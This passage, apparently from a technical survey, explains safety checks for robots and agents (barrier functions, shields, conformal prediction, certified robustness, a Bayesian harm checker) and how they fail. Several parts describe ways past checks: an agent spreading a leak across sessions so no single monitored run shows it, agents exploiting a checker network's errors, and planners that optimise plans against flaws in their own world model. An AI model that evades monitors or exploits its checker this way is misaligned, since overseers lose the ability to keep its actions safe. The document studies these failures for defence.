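Runs may also come one after another. Clarkson and Schneider consider a secret split into k shares, where the system must not reveal all of them across all its runs. An agent that reveals a different digit of a four-digit code in each of four sessions breaks a rule of this kind, but no single session shows the violation. To detect it, a monitor must remember earlier sessions. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) describes a basic algorithm that stores every run so far and tracks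 each combination that includes the new one. For the thousandth run, that means 999 pairs if the rule compares two runs, or about half a million combinations if it compares three.

Observing a system's runs cannot establish whether it meets a requirement that certain runs must exist. McCullough's generalised noninterference, for example, requires that for any two runs of the system there is a third that combines the secret inputs of one with everything public in the other. If that third run is missing from the log, it may not have happened yet. Checking the requirement takes a model of the system and a search of all its runs. Finkbeiner reports that this is possible for finite models, but that in general the computation required grows exponentially with every switch in the requirement between "for all runs" and "there is a run".

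### Barrier functions, shields and rules of the road

Engineers have used invariants to build several kinds of working safety checks. These differ mainly in the method used to find the invariant and the assumptions required.

For machines that move continuously, the usual tool is a control barrier function. This is a function h of the state that is zero or more inside the safe set and negative outside it. In every state, some available control input must satisfy

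dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. So h may fall quickly while it is large, must fall more slowly near the edge of the safe set, and may not fall at all on the edge. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the main theorem, that any sufficiently smooth controller choosing among these inputs keeps the system in the safe set. In practice a filter takes the input that the planner wants and changes it as little as the condition allows.

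For the robot, h can be the margin d − v²/(2b). If the robot's acceleration is u, the margin changes at a rate of −v(1 + u/b). Let α(h) be h per second. At 15 metres from the wall and 6 metres per second, the margin is 6 metres, and the robot may hold its speed but not increase it. At 10 metres and the same speed, the margin is 1 metre, and the filter makes the robot brake at 1.67 metres per second squared or harder. The robot slows earlier and less abruptly than it does under the once-a-second check.

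When a machine's brakes or motors are limited, the safe set has to be smaller than the set of states that break no rule. Ames and colleagues find it by choosing a fallback manoeuvre, following it in the model from the current state, and defining h as the smallest clearance along the way. If the fallback is full braking, the smallest clearance is the distance left when the robot has stopped, which is again d − v²/(2b).

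All this assumes that the equations of motion are right. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays within a relaxed version of the safe set. On a wet floor, the relaxed set could include states where the robot is against the wall, so designers need to add a margin for the largest disturbance they expect.

A shield does the same job for systems with a finite number of states and a rule written in temporal logic. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) presents one for programs that learn by trial and error and would otherwise have to cause accidents to learn to avoid them. One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, users draw off 0 to 1, and the valve must stay in each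 position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

The shield keeps the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The tank wouldn't overflow in the next second, but the valve would have to stay open for three seconds, and 6 litres could flow in during that time if nobody draws water. To find such limits, Alshiekh and colleagues combine the automaton for the rule, which records how long the valve has been in its position, with a simplified model of the tank, giving 602 states in total. An algorithm treats the combined model as a game against the surroundings and finds the states from which the controller can stay safe whatever the surroundings do. The shield allows exactly the actions that are certain to lead to another of these states. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that at least one such action is always available, and that the shield blocks no action that would be safe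 to allow under the model of the tank.

The proof assumes that the simplified model covers everything the real tank can do. If a burst of pressure sends in 3 litres a second, a valve that opens at 93 litres lets the level reach 102, and the shield is not guaranteed to work in that case. When the surroundings do something the model doesn't allow, the algorithm counts the game as a win for the controller, because the shield only has to work where the model is right.

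No one can fully model how other drivers on a road will behave. Assume-guarantee reasoning deals with this by proving that each participant stays safe as long as the others keep to stated limits. Mitsch and colleagues show how the required distance depends on these limits. If people may walk towards the robot at up to 1.5 metres per second, the distance rises from 18.75 metres to 25.5. The guarantee also becomes weaker, because the proof shows only that the robot will be standing still if someone runs into it.

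Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, apply the method to traffic. They worry about "butterfly effects", innocent-looking actions that lead to an accident much later. Their rules give every car a safe following distance. Suppose two cars drive at 20 metres per second. The rear driver reacts within one second, may gain up to 2 metres per second in that time, and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared or harder. If the front car never brakes harder than 8 metres per second squared, the rear car must stay at least 56.5 metres behind. The gap must become unsafe before any collision, and from that moment both cars must respond as the rules specify. By induction over these moments, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that there are no collisions if every car obeys the rules.

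The argument is not circular, even though each car relies on the others, because each relies only on what the others have done up to now. The first car to break a rule must therefore do so while all the others are still keeping theirs. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked proof for motion along the lane and derives monitors that measure how well simulated cars agree with the model. The assumptions can still fail, for example if the front car hits a fallen tree and stops dead, in which case the rear car needs 81.5 metres to stop.

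### Is the failure in the plan or in the check?

When checking each step fails to guarantee a safety property, the fault is nearly always in the check used. Suppose the system's behaviour is fully known and its state is augmented with whatever history the property depends on. Let V be the set of viable augmented states, now in the strict sense that some way of acting stays safe whatever the surroundings do. A check that approves an action only if every possible next state is in V satisfies all the conditions of the induction proof, provided the system starts in V. It is also as permissive as a check can be, because any action it refuses might lead to a state from which safety cannot be guaranteed. Such a check prevents leaks through email, overspent budgets and closed passages, as long as it receives the full augmented state.

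A per-step check still depends on analysing whole trajectories, because working out V requires looking many steps ahead, as the 93-litre limit shows. The check runs quickly because its designer has already done this work. For a robot in a corridor, equations of motion make the work feasible. An office agent has no comparable model of its colleagues, its files and the web, and its check may be unable to detect that a contractor has joined a mailing list. The ideal check for such an agent can be defined in theory, but no one knows how to build it.

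Some requirements can only be checked over a whole plan or a whole system. No per-step check can ensure that the robot eventually delivers its parcel, and no check that examines runs one at a time can establish that the agent's emails are independent of the payroll. The induction also requires every approved step to always preserve the invariant. If a step preserves it only 999 times out of 1,000, the risk of a violation grows with the length of the plan.

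## How do small risks at each step add up over a whole plan?

A check that lets a dangerous action through once in 1,000 times looks reliable for a single action but gives poor protection over a plan of 1,000 actions. If the steps fail independently, the chance that all of them go well is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one failure.

### Adding up the risks

Real steps rarely fail independently. The delivery robot brakes badly on a wet floor, and a floor that is wet at the first step is usually still wet at the last. Let Fₜ be the event that step t breaks the safety rule. However the failures depend on one another,

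P(F₁ or F₂ or … or Fₙ) ≤ P(F₁) + P(F₂) + … + P(Fₙ).

The probability that at least one step fails is at most the sum of the steps' individual failure probabilities. This is the union bound, also called Boole's inequality. It holds because a run in which several steps fail counts several times in the sum but only once in that probability. For 100 steps at 0.1% each, the bound is 10%, slightly above the 9.5% for independent steps. For 1,000 steps, it is 100%, which gives no information.

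The risk of a whole plan can be far lower than the sum of the risks of its steps. Suppose a faulty sensor makes every step fail on one trip in 1,000, and nothing else goes wrong. Each step then has a 0.1% risk, and so does the whole trip. But if two steps never fail on the same trip, the risks do add up, and every trip of 1,000 steps has a failure. So if we know only that each of the 1,000 steps has a 0.1% risk, the risk of the whole plan could be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%.

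Designers can start with a risk budget for the whole plan and use the bound to divide it among the steps. If a 200-step plan may fail 5% of the time, each step can have a 0.025% chance of failure. The shares need not be equal. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies the bound to a planner whose confidence level varies over time. A robot using such a planner could accept a 0.25% risk at each of ten steps through a busy doorway, using half the budget, and keep the other 190 steps to about 0.013% each.

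Some designers limit the expected total cost of a run instead of the probability of a violation. If each violation counts as 1, the expected total equals the sum on the right side of the union bound, so keeping it to 0.05 also keeps the probability of any violation within 5%. Looser limits are harder to interpret. An average of one collision per trip could describe a robot that brushes the wall once on every trip, or one that gets stuck on one trip in 100 and hits the wall 100 times. An agent can also meet a limit on expected spending while exceeding that amount on most trips. An office agent that spends €1,050 on nine trips out of ten and nothing on the tenth has an expected cost of €945, which is within a €1,000 limit.

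### Testing steps or testing runs

Testers can use the rule of three to show that a risk is small. After n independent trials without a failure, they can be 95% confident that the risk per trial is at most 3/n. If each trial fails with probability p, all n succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The earlier figure of three failures per million miles for a self-driving car comes from this rule.

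A tester needs 12,000 steps without a failure to show that each step of a 200-step plan has at most a 0.025% risk of failure. Showing directly that the whole plan has at most a 5% risk takes 60 runs without a failure, which is also 12,000 steps, so the robot drives the same distance either way.

Counting runs assumes that the runs are independent and that later runs will take place under the same conditions, but the steps within a run may depend on each other in any way. Counting steps assumes that every step is an independent trial with the same risk. Under that assumption, the result can be applied to other plans, giving 1.25% for 50 steps and 10% for 400, but the assumption is usually false. Twelve thousand steps along an empty corridor provide little evidence about the risk at doorways, and brakes that overheat fail only late in a run.

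A tester could drop the assumption of equal risk by treating each of the 200 positions in the plan separately. But 60 runs give only 60 trials of each position, which can only show that the risk at each is at most 5%, and these limits add up to a useless 1,000%. Testing whole runs avoids that sum, but if all 60 runs take place on one dry afternoon, they test the plan in only one set of weather conditions.

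Sixty runs are enough only because 5% is a lax target. To limit the risk to one in 10,000 runs, the rule of three requires 30,000 runs.

### Conformal prediction for whole trajectories

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses recorded trajectories to calculate how far a planner should stay from a pedestrian, which a record of successful runs doesn't provide. Suppose a robot crosses a hospital lobby while a neural network predicts where people will walk. The designer takes K recorded trajectories that weren't used to train the network, called the calibration set, and scores each one by the distance between the predicted and actual position. If a new person's trajectory comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all K + 1 scores.

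With 19 recorded trajectories, the new score has a one in twenty chance of being the largest of the twenty. A circle around the prediction, with the largest recorded error as its radius, therefore contains the person at least 95% of the time. This holds however good or bad the network is, though a bad network produces a wide circle. For K recorded trajectories and an error rate δ, the radius is the ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉-th smallest score. That score exists only if K is at least (1 − δ)/δ, which is 19 when δ is 5%.

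A plan needs a circle for every step. In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) compute each circle separately and use the union bound to divide the total allowed failure probability, δ, among the steps. If δ is 5% over 200 steps, each circle may fail 0.025% of the time, which requires at least 3,999 calibration trajectories. They prove that a robot that replans at every step and keeps clear of the circles stays safe for the whole run with probability 1 − δ, provided it can find a permitted plan each time.

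In their simulation of three pedestrians over 20 steps, 498 of 500 test trajectories (99.6%) stayed inside all their circles. The target was 95%, so the circles were wider than necessary. Their second test, a simulated car at a crossing with four pedestrians, departs from the theorem in two ways. The drive lasted 60 steps, but with only 1,500 calibration trajectories they divided the 5% by 30 instead of 60, so the union bound limits the risk for the full drive only to 10%. They also let the planner relax the safety distance when necessary. The car broke the distance rule in one of 100 runs. That result alone puts the risk below about 4.7% with 95% confidence.

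Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, avoid the division by giving each whole trajectory a single score,

R = max(α₁R₁, α₂R₂, …, α_T R_T),

where Rₜ is the prediction error at step t and αₜ is a weight. One calibration on this score covers all the steps together, so 19 trajectories are again enough for 5%, whether the plan has 20 steps or 200. Without the weights, the large errors at the end of a trajectory would set the radius for every step, and the first circle would be as wide as the last. The weights have to come from a separate set of trajectories, because weights fitted to the calibration set would make its own errors look too small.

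With a target of 95%, this method covered 95.6% of simulated pedestrian trajectories and the union bound covered 99.5%. For the altitude of a simulated fighter jet, the figures were 95.3% and 99.3%. This method's smaller circles leave the robot more room to move. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) uses the same method to get tighter bounds on trajectories.

Nineteen trajectories give a weaker guarantee than 60 successful runs do. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) explain in their survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* that the 95% is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn. The coverage from one particular set follows a beta distribution. With 19 trajectories, there is a 38% chance that the true coverage is below 95%, and a 14% chance that it is below 90%. A designer who uses the largest recorded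 score needs 59 trajectories to be 95% confident that this robot's circles cover at least 95% of trajectories, which matches the rule of three's 60 apart from rounding.

### When the plan changes what people do

The method depends on the new trajectory coming from the same source as the recorded ones, so Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues assume that the robot's actions do not change how the pedestrians move. A planner can easily break this assumption. For example, suppose the designer records people walking past a slow robot and computes small circles, and the planner uses the extra room to drive faster. People then step aside or hesitate in ways that the recordings don't contain.

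In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) simulated a pedestrian who moves away from an approaching car, using a predictor that ignores the car. The pedestrian was supposed to stay inside the predicted region in 90% of runs. That share fell to nearly zero both with a single calibration at the start and with a new calibration after every change of plan, though with repeated calibration it recovered once the plan stopped changing. The 90% guarantee had failed, although a pedestrian who leaves the region is not necessarily hit, especially when backing away. In a second simulation, with five drones that had learned to avoid collisions, no method produced a collision in any run, because the drones' behaviour barely depended on the change of plan.

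Their fix adds a margin to the measured radius to cover the others' reaction to the new plan. If changing any action by at most d can shift the others' trajectories by at most βd, the margin must be βd. This is circular, because d depends on the new plan, which depends on the new radius. They resolve this by assuming a limit on how strongly the plan responds to the radius, and combine the two sensitivities into one number, κ. When the measured radius q is smaller than the current radius r, the next radius is (q + κr)/(1 + κ). In the drone simulation, κ was 0.6, the starting radius was 8 metres and the first measurement was 1.31 metres, so the next radius was 3.82 metres. After five rounds it was about 1 metre.

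The repair requires a first plan that is already safe and a trustworthy value for β, and no one has such a value for hurried visitors in a hospital lobby. Risk also adds up across updates. In these simulations, each new radius was allowed up to a 5% chance of being wrong because of an unlucky batch of calibration data. Over twenty updates, the union bound adds these allowances up to 100%, so it gives no assurance that all the radii were right.

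Other methods give weaker guarantees. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) repeatedly recalibrates on data from the current controller until both the calibration and the controller stop changing. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that some related methods guarantee only that the process converges, and others only a long-run average error rate. An average error rate of 5% over a year would allow two weeks in which every prediction failed.

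Even when there are no pedestrians, a network that predicts the results of a robot's plans can be right about 95% of plans drawn at random and wrong about the one the planner picks. This is because optimisation can favour outcomes that the model predicts too optimistically, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Safe World Models*.

### Certificates for the total reward

Research on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, has its own version of the choice between steps and runs. There the threat is an attacker who slightly alters what the agent observes. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, certify single actions by averaging the agent's estimate of each action's value over random noise in the observation. A small alteration can shift such an average only slightly. If the best and second-best actions have averaged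 values q₁ and q₂, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the agent's choice stays the same for any alteration smaller than

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For values of 0.7 and 0.5 this radius is 0.26σ.

If the attack stays below the certified radius at every step, no action changes and the total reward stays the same. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) object in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* that this guarantee fails if the radius is too small at even one step. In the video game Pong, the paddle's movement hardly matters while the ball is flying away, but a certificate built from single steps still requires that action to be stable.

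Kumar and colleagues certify the run as a whole. The attacker can adapt to everything that has happened so far, but the square root of the summed squares of all the alterations can't exceed a budget B. They prove that the worst case is no worse than if the attacker used the whole budget on one number in the first observation. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, an agent that succeeds with probability p without an attack still succeeds with probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ) under attack. A 99% success rate therefore stays at or above 91% when B equals σ, and at or above 63% when B is twice σ. Success can be any yes-or-no fact about the run. Kumar and colleagues use a threshold on the reward, but "no collision" would work equally well, so this is one of the few certificates that apply directly to a trajectory-level property.

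A certificate still covers less alteration per step as plans get longer. An attacker who makes the same small alteration at each of 200 steps uses √200, or about 14, times the budget needed for a single alteration. The total grows with the square root of the plan's length, more slowly than under the union bound, but over 200 steps a certificate for B = σ covers a steady alteration of only 0.07σ per step.

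Wu and colleagues also compute lower bounds on total reward, and later work has extended both lines of research. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) covers other ways of measuring an attack, such as the number of actions it changes. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains agents to have larger certified radii by breaking the radius for the whole run into radii for single steps.

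A bound on average reward is weak evidence of safety. If a perfect run earns 100 and a crash costs at least 50, a certified average of 90 still allows a crash in up to 20% of runs. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) partly addresses this by certifying a measure that also penalises variation between runs. Agents trained to be moderately risk-averse got better certificates, but very risk-averse ones became so cautious that their certificates got worse.

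All these guarantees apply only to the agent with noise added. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), that noise cut the success rate to about 65% even when there was no attack. The recommended system therefore runs without the noise, so the certificate doesn't apply to it.

### A bound on harm for each action

Failure counts, calibration sets and added noise all require many runs in advance. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) try to bound the probability of harm when an agent proposes an action, while the safety checker is still learning how the world works. The checker starts with a list of theories about the world, each with a prior probability, and updates these probabilities as observations arrive. It calculates the probability that the action causes harm under each plausible theory, and blocks the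 action if the highest of these exceeds a threshold C.

The checker ranks theories by current probability to decide which are plausible. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Bengio and colleagues prove that if the true theory is among those ranked, and α is less than δ times its prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the pessimistic answer is never below the true probability of harm.

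The guarantee covers all times and all proposed actions at once, so the agent pays δ only once per run. The permitted harm C does accumulate. By the union bound, the probability of any harm over n approved actions is at most

δ + nC.

To limit the total risk to 5% over 200 actions, a designer might set δ at 1% and C at 0.02%. If the true theory had a prior probability of one in a million, α would have to be below one in 100 million, so the checker would have to consider some very implausible theories.

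Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated ten-armed slot machine that explodes when a payout exceeds a threshold. Each game lasts up to 25 pulls. One checker was given the true probability of an explosion, and even it let many games end in explosions when C was 10%. With a 10% risk on each pull, the chance of an explosion within 25 pulls is 93%. To keep that chance within 5%, C would have to be 0.2%. The checker that had to estimate the probability blocked almost every pull when α was small, so few games ended in explosions and the agent earned little. When α was large, it usually underestimated the danger of arms that would explode half the time.

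In this experiment, a game ended when the checker had blocked every arm. The hospital robot in its closed passage can't end its task that way, so its checker has to look further ahead than the next state. The theorem allows this because a proposal can be more than a single action. The checker could use each theory to estimate the probability that a whole 200-step plan causes harm, and apply a 4% threshold once. This would require predictions 200 steps ahead, and errors can grow over that many steps.

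Over an unlimited series of actions, any fixed C above zero eventually exhausts the budget. The allowances would have to shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite, for example in proportion to 1/t² for the t-th action. With a total of 5%, the thousandth action could carry a risk of only about three in 100 million. At that point a designer would do better to use an invariant, which permits no risk as long as its model is right.

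The theorem holds for every possible proposal, so an agent cannot defeat the exact bound by searching for a proposal that the checker misjudges. Conformal prediction does not protect against such a search. But the exact bound is infeasible to compute for realistic lists of theories, so Bengio and colleagues expect a neural network to estimate it. They leave open how to stop an agent from learning to exploit that network's mistakes.

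## How does a planner with a learned world model choose, and when does more search make the choice worse?

A planner with a learned world model predicts the outcomes of thousands of candidate plans and acts on the one with the best score. Because the scores come from predictions, the top-scoring plan may be good, or the model may have overrated it. A longer search finds more plans of both kinds. If the model's errors are large compared with the real differences between plans, a longer search mostly finds overrated ones, and the planner can choose worse plans the longer it searches.

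### From a camera image to a plan

Researchers study such planners mainly on small simulated tasks. In PushT, a disc pushes a T-shaped block into a marked position. In Wall, a dot must reach a point beyond a wall with a single door. In Cube, a robot arm moves a cube. The planner receives an image of the current scene and an image of the goal.

Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, and Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe two world models for tasks like these. Each consists of an encoder and a predictor. The encoder turns an image o into a list of numbers z, called a latent state. The predictor takes a latent state and an action and returns a prediction of the next latent state:

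zₜ = enc(oₜ), ẑₜ₊₁ = pred(zₜ, aₜ).

Zhou and colleagues use the encoder from an existing image model unchanged, while Maes and colleagues train the encoder and predictor together. In both cases, training reduces the average squared distance between predicted and actual latent states in recorded trajectories.

To simulate a plan, the computer applies the predictor repeatedly, feeding each predicted state back in with the next action. After H steps, it scores the plan by ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖², the squared distance between the predicted final state and the encoded goal image, with lower scores being better.

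A PushT plan usually consists of 25 movements in two dimensions, which makes 50 numbers, far too many for the planner to try every combination. Most planners of this kind therefore use a random search called the cross-entropy method. With the settings that *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) lists, it works as follows:

1. Draw 300 candidate plans at random, taking each number from its own normal distribution.
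2. Predict the outcome of every candidate and compute its cost.
3. Keep the 30 candidates with the lowest cost.
4. Set the mean and standard deviation of each distribution to those of the 30.
5. Go back to step 1, for 30 rounds in all.

After scoring 9,000 candidates, the planner returns the mean of the last 30 plans. Suppose the first number in a plan sets how far to move right. In the first round, the sampled values scatter around zero. If the best 30 candidates move right by 0.8 on average, the next 300 scatter around 0.8, usually less widely. Over successive rounds, the search narrows to a region where the predicted cost is low, but the real cost there may not be low.

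Prediction errors build up over the imagined steps, so Maes and colleagues recommend replanning after the first few actions. Planners in benchmark tests often replan less frequently. In *Sensorimotor World Models*, the planner plans five blocks of five actions, and the robot carries out all 25 actions before the planner replans.

Dreamer, a family of systems, instead uses a world model to train a policy on imagined trajectories. Maes and colleagues explain that the finished policy then runs without the world model. It doesn't compare candidate plans at run time. Wang and colleagues point out that the policy can still retain biases from its imagined experience, but training ends before run time, so testers can examine the finished policy. A planner runs a new search every time it plans, and each search can exploit the model's errors. Some systems fall between these two approaches. *Reinforced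 Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) uses a fixed world model to train a network that improves plans at run time. The network can learn to exploit the world model's errors, and further fine-tuning reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it.

### Accurate predictions and good rankings

Suppose a hospital robot compares 300 routes to a ward. Each route's score is its duration in seconds, plus 1,000 if the robot falls down the stairs, and the robot picks the route with the lowest predicted score. One world model predicts every score 10 seconds too low. This doesn't change the ranking, so the robot still takes the best route.

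Another model predicts the cost of 299 routes exactly. The last route passes the top of a staircase, where the robot would fall after 50 seconds. Its true cost is 1,050, but the model leaves out the fall and predicts 50, the lowest of its 300 predictions. The planner therefore chooses this route and the robot falls down the stairs, even though the model's average error over all 300 routes is only 3.3 seconds, a third of the first model's. An error that changes which candidate comes first is called a ranking error.

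Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, tested whether more accurate predictions lead to better choices of plan. They had a simulator carry out 128 candidate plans from each of several hundred starting states, then trained existing world models further in 18 combinations of model, task and training method. Prediction error fell in all 18, but the choice of plans improved unevenly. For example, error fell by 23% in both a PushT model and a Cube model. On PushT, this closed 57% of the gap between the original model's choices and those made with perfect predictions. On Cube, it closed 8%, which was within the range of chance. The extra training changed 80% of the choices on Cube, but slightly more of them got worse than better.

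Part of the explanation is that all candidates share some of the error. In the original models, between 35% and 83% of the variation in the cost error was a constant for each starting state, like the 10 seconds in the hospital. Training can remove this shared error without changing any choices. Lu and colleagues therefore measured only the error that remains after the best shift and rescaling of all the predicted costs. The drop in this remaining error had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the improvement in choices, compared with 0.61 for ordinary prediction error.

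There is also a guarantee. Let c be the true cost of a plan and ĉ its predicted cost, and suppose the two differ by at most ε for every candidate. If the planner picks plan j and the best plan is k, then

c(j) ≤ ĉ(j) + ε ≤ ĉ(k) + ε ≤ c(k) + 2ε.

The middle step holds because the planner picked j, so ĉ(j) can't be higher than ĉ(k). The chosen plan's true cost is therefore at most 2ε above that of the best candidate. If every predicted duration is within 5 seconds of the true one, the robot's plan takes at most 10 seconds longer than the fastest candidate. Lu and colleagues prove a stronger version in which ε is the largest error left after the shift and rescaling, so ε is zero for the model that is always 10 seconds too low.

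Under this bound, the planner never picks a hazardous candidate if every such candidate's true cost is more than 2ε above that of the best safe one. This requires the cost to include the hazard and ε to cover the worst error on any candidate the planner might generate. The average error over recorded trajectories is a poor guide to that worst case. In the staircase example, ε is 1,000 although the average error is 3.3. A high correlation between predicted and true costs across all candidates doesn't help much either, because the cross-entropy method acts only on those with low predicted costs, as *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) notes.

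### The optimizer's curse

A planner that picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost tends to pick one whose cost the model underestimates, even if the model's errors average zero across all candidates. Suppose 300 plans are equally good and each prediction has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The planner picks the plan whose cost the model underestimates most, and that underestimate averages about 2.9σ. Decision theorists call this effect the optimizer's curse.

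The curse also biases the planner towards unfamiliar plans. Suppose 290 of the plans resemble the training data and have errors with a standard deviation of 1, while the other ten are unusual and have errors with a standard deviation of 5. The largest overestimate will be about 2.9 units among the familiar plans and about 7.7 among the unusual ones, so the planner will nearly always pick one of the ten unusual plans.

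Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, give a bound for N candidates. On average, the true cost of the chosen plan exceeds that of the best candidate by no more than

2σ√(2 log N),

where σ is the scale of the errors that differ between candidates. This comes to 6.8σ for 300 candidates and 8.5σ for 9,000. Thirty times as many candidates raise the bound by only a quarter, which suggests that longer searches should do little damage. But the bound assumes that someone fixes the list of candidates without regard to the errors. The cross-entropy method draws each new batch around the previous winners, so if those won because of errors, the next batch comes from a region where errors are larger. Then σ itself can grow during the search.

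### When planning longer makes the plan worse

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested this by carrying out the planner's current plan after every round of search, always from the same starting state. On 148 Wall problems with DINO-WM, the success rate rose to 0.56 after 11 rounds, then fell to 0.39 after the usual 30 and 0.28 after 60. The predicted cost kept falling throughout, but the true cost, computed from the image the simulator actually reached, rose after round 11.

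A plan is called adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails when carried out. The name comes from adversarial examples in image recognition, where someone adjusts an image until a classifier labels it a cat although it looks nothing like one. Similarly, the planner adjusts a plan until the model predicts success. This can happen without anyone intending harm, though an attacker could also cause ranking errors deliberately.

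Tian and colleagues compare planners by their adversarial rate. This is the share of problems that the final plan fails, among those that the plan solved after at least one round. On Wall, the plan solved 122 problems after at least one round, and the final plan failed 64 of them (52%).

They measured this rate in thirteen settings, using DINO-WM, LeWorldModel and JEPA-WM. Some settings replace the cross-entropy method (CEM) with model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which averages all its candidates, giving more weight to those with lower costs. The last two columns give the final plan's success rate with and without a remedy called the round-trip check. Reacher is a two-jointed arm, and TwoRoom and PointMaze are navigation tasks.

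| Task | World model | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success alone | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM | MPPI | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | CEM | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| Reacher | LeWorldModel | CEM | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | MPPI | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Cube | LeWorldModel | MPPI | 17% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Cube | LeWorldModel | CEM | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
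| Wall | JEPA-WM | CEM | 14% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| PushT | LeWorldModel | CEM | 8% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| TwoRoom | LeWorldModel | CEM | 7% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| TwoRoom | LeWorldModel | MPPI | 7% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | CEM | 6% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| PushT | DINO-WM | CEM | 0% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| PointMaze | DINO-WM | CEM | 0% | 1.00 | 0.92 |

In seven of the thirteen settings, the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8% of them.

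The adversarial rate overstates how much the search deteriorates, because it counts a problem as solved if the plan from any round succeeded. On Cube with CEM, the final plan failed on 25 of the 152 problems solved in at least one round, but the overall success rate fell only from 0.68 at its best to 0.64 at the end. Later rounds must have solved new problems that offset many of those losses. A planner whose plans succeeded at random half the time would have an adversarial rate of about 50% without getting any worse. Such fluctuation can't explain the long decline on Wall.

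These figures count failed tasks, not harm. A failed Wall plan leaves a dot on the wrong side of a wall, and a failed Cube plan leaves a cube in the wrong place. A real robot following an adversarial plan might stop harmlessly short of its goal or drive into someone, and the experiments don't show how often each would happen.

Tian and colleagues tested whether a safety checker could recognise bad plans from the model's predictions. They tried several scores on problems that an earlier plan had solved. For each score, they report the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen failing plan as more suspicious than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 0.5. The predicted cost reached 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example did slightly worse than guessing. The best of the other tests for unfamiliar predictions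 reached 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on Cube. The planner had optimised these predictions to look like the goal, which looks familiar. Scoring plans by the share of their actions outside the training range, instead of by the predictions, worked a little better on Wall, reaching 0.63.

Limiting every action to the training range raised success on Wall from 0.39 to 0.52, but lowered it from 0.77 to 0.70 on TwoRoom and slightly on Cube. Even without the limit, only 3% of the actions on Cube were out of range. The bad plans there combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted, so a per-step check on the actions would have approved nearly all of them.

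### The mislabelled positions behind the Wall result

Much of the trouble on Wall comes from a fault in the training data. The dot moves two units for each unit of action in the recorded images, but only one in the positions stored with them. DINO-WM learned both, and so underestimated by half how much an action changes the position. The planner exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large.

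Tian and colleagues corrected the positions and trained the model a little further. Success rose from 0.39 to 0.82, and the adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5%. The same extra training with the old labels gave a success rate of only 0.42 on a sample of 50 problems. The 52% is therefore a poor guide to how a planner with clean data would perform. It does show that a data fault can lead a planner to choose plans that fail even when prediction error on held-out data looks normal, as it did here because the held-out data has the same wrong labels.

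### Checking a plan against its own prediction

A plan, unlike an image, includes a list of actions that should explain its predicted states, and the round-trip check tests whether they do. Tian and colleagues train a small network g to infer actions from pairs of real latent states. They apply g to the predicted states of a candidate plan and compare the inferred actions with the planned ones. A large mismatch suggests that the predicted motion could not have come from the planned actions.

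DINO-WM and LeWorldModel predict one state for every five actions, so the network cannot recover each action. A dot that moves right for two steps and then waits for three ends up in the same place as one that waits for three steps and then moves right for two. The network can recover only the sum of the five movements. On TwoRoom, it explained 96% of the variation in these sums, while a version that predicted the individual actions did no better than always guessing their average.

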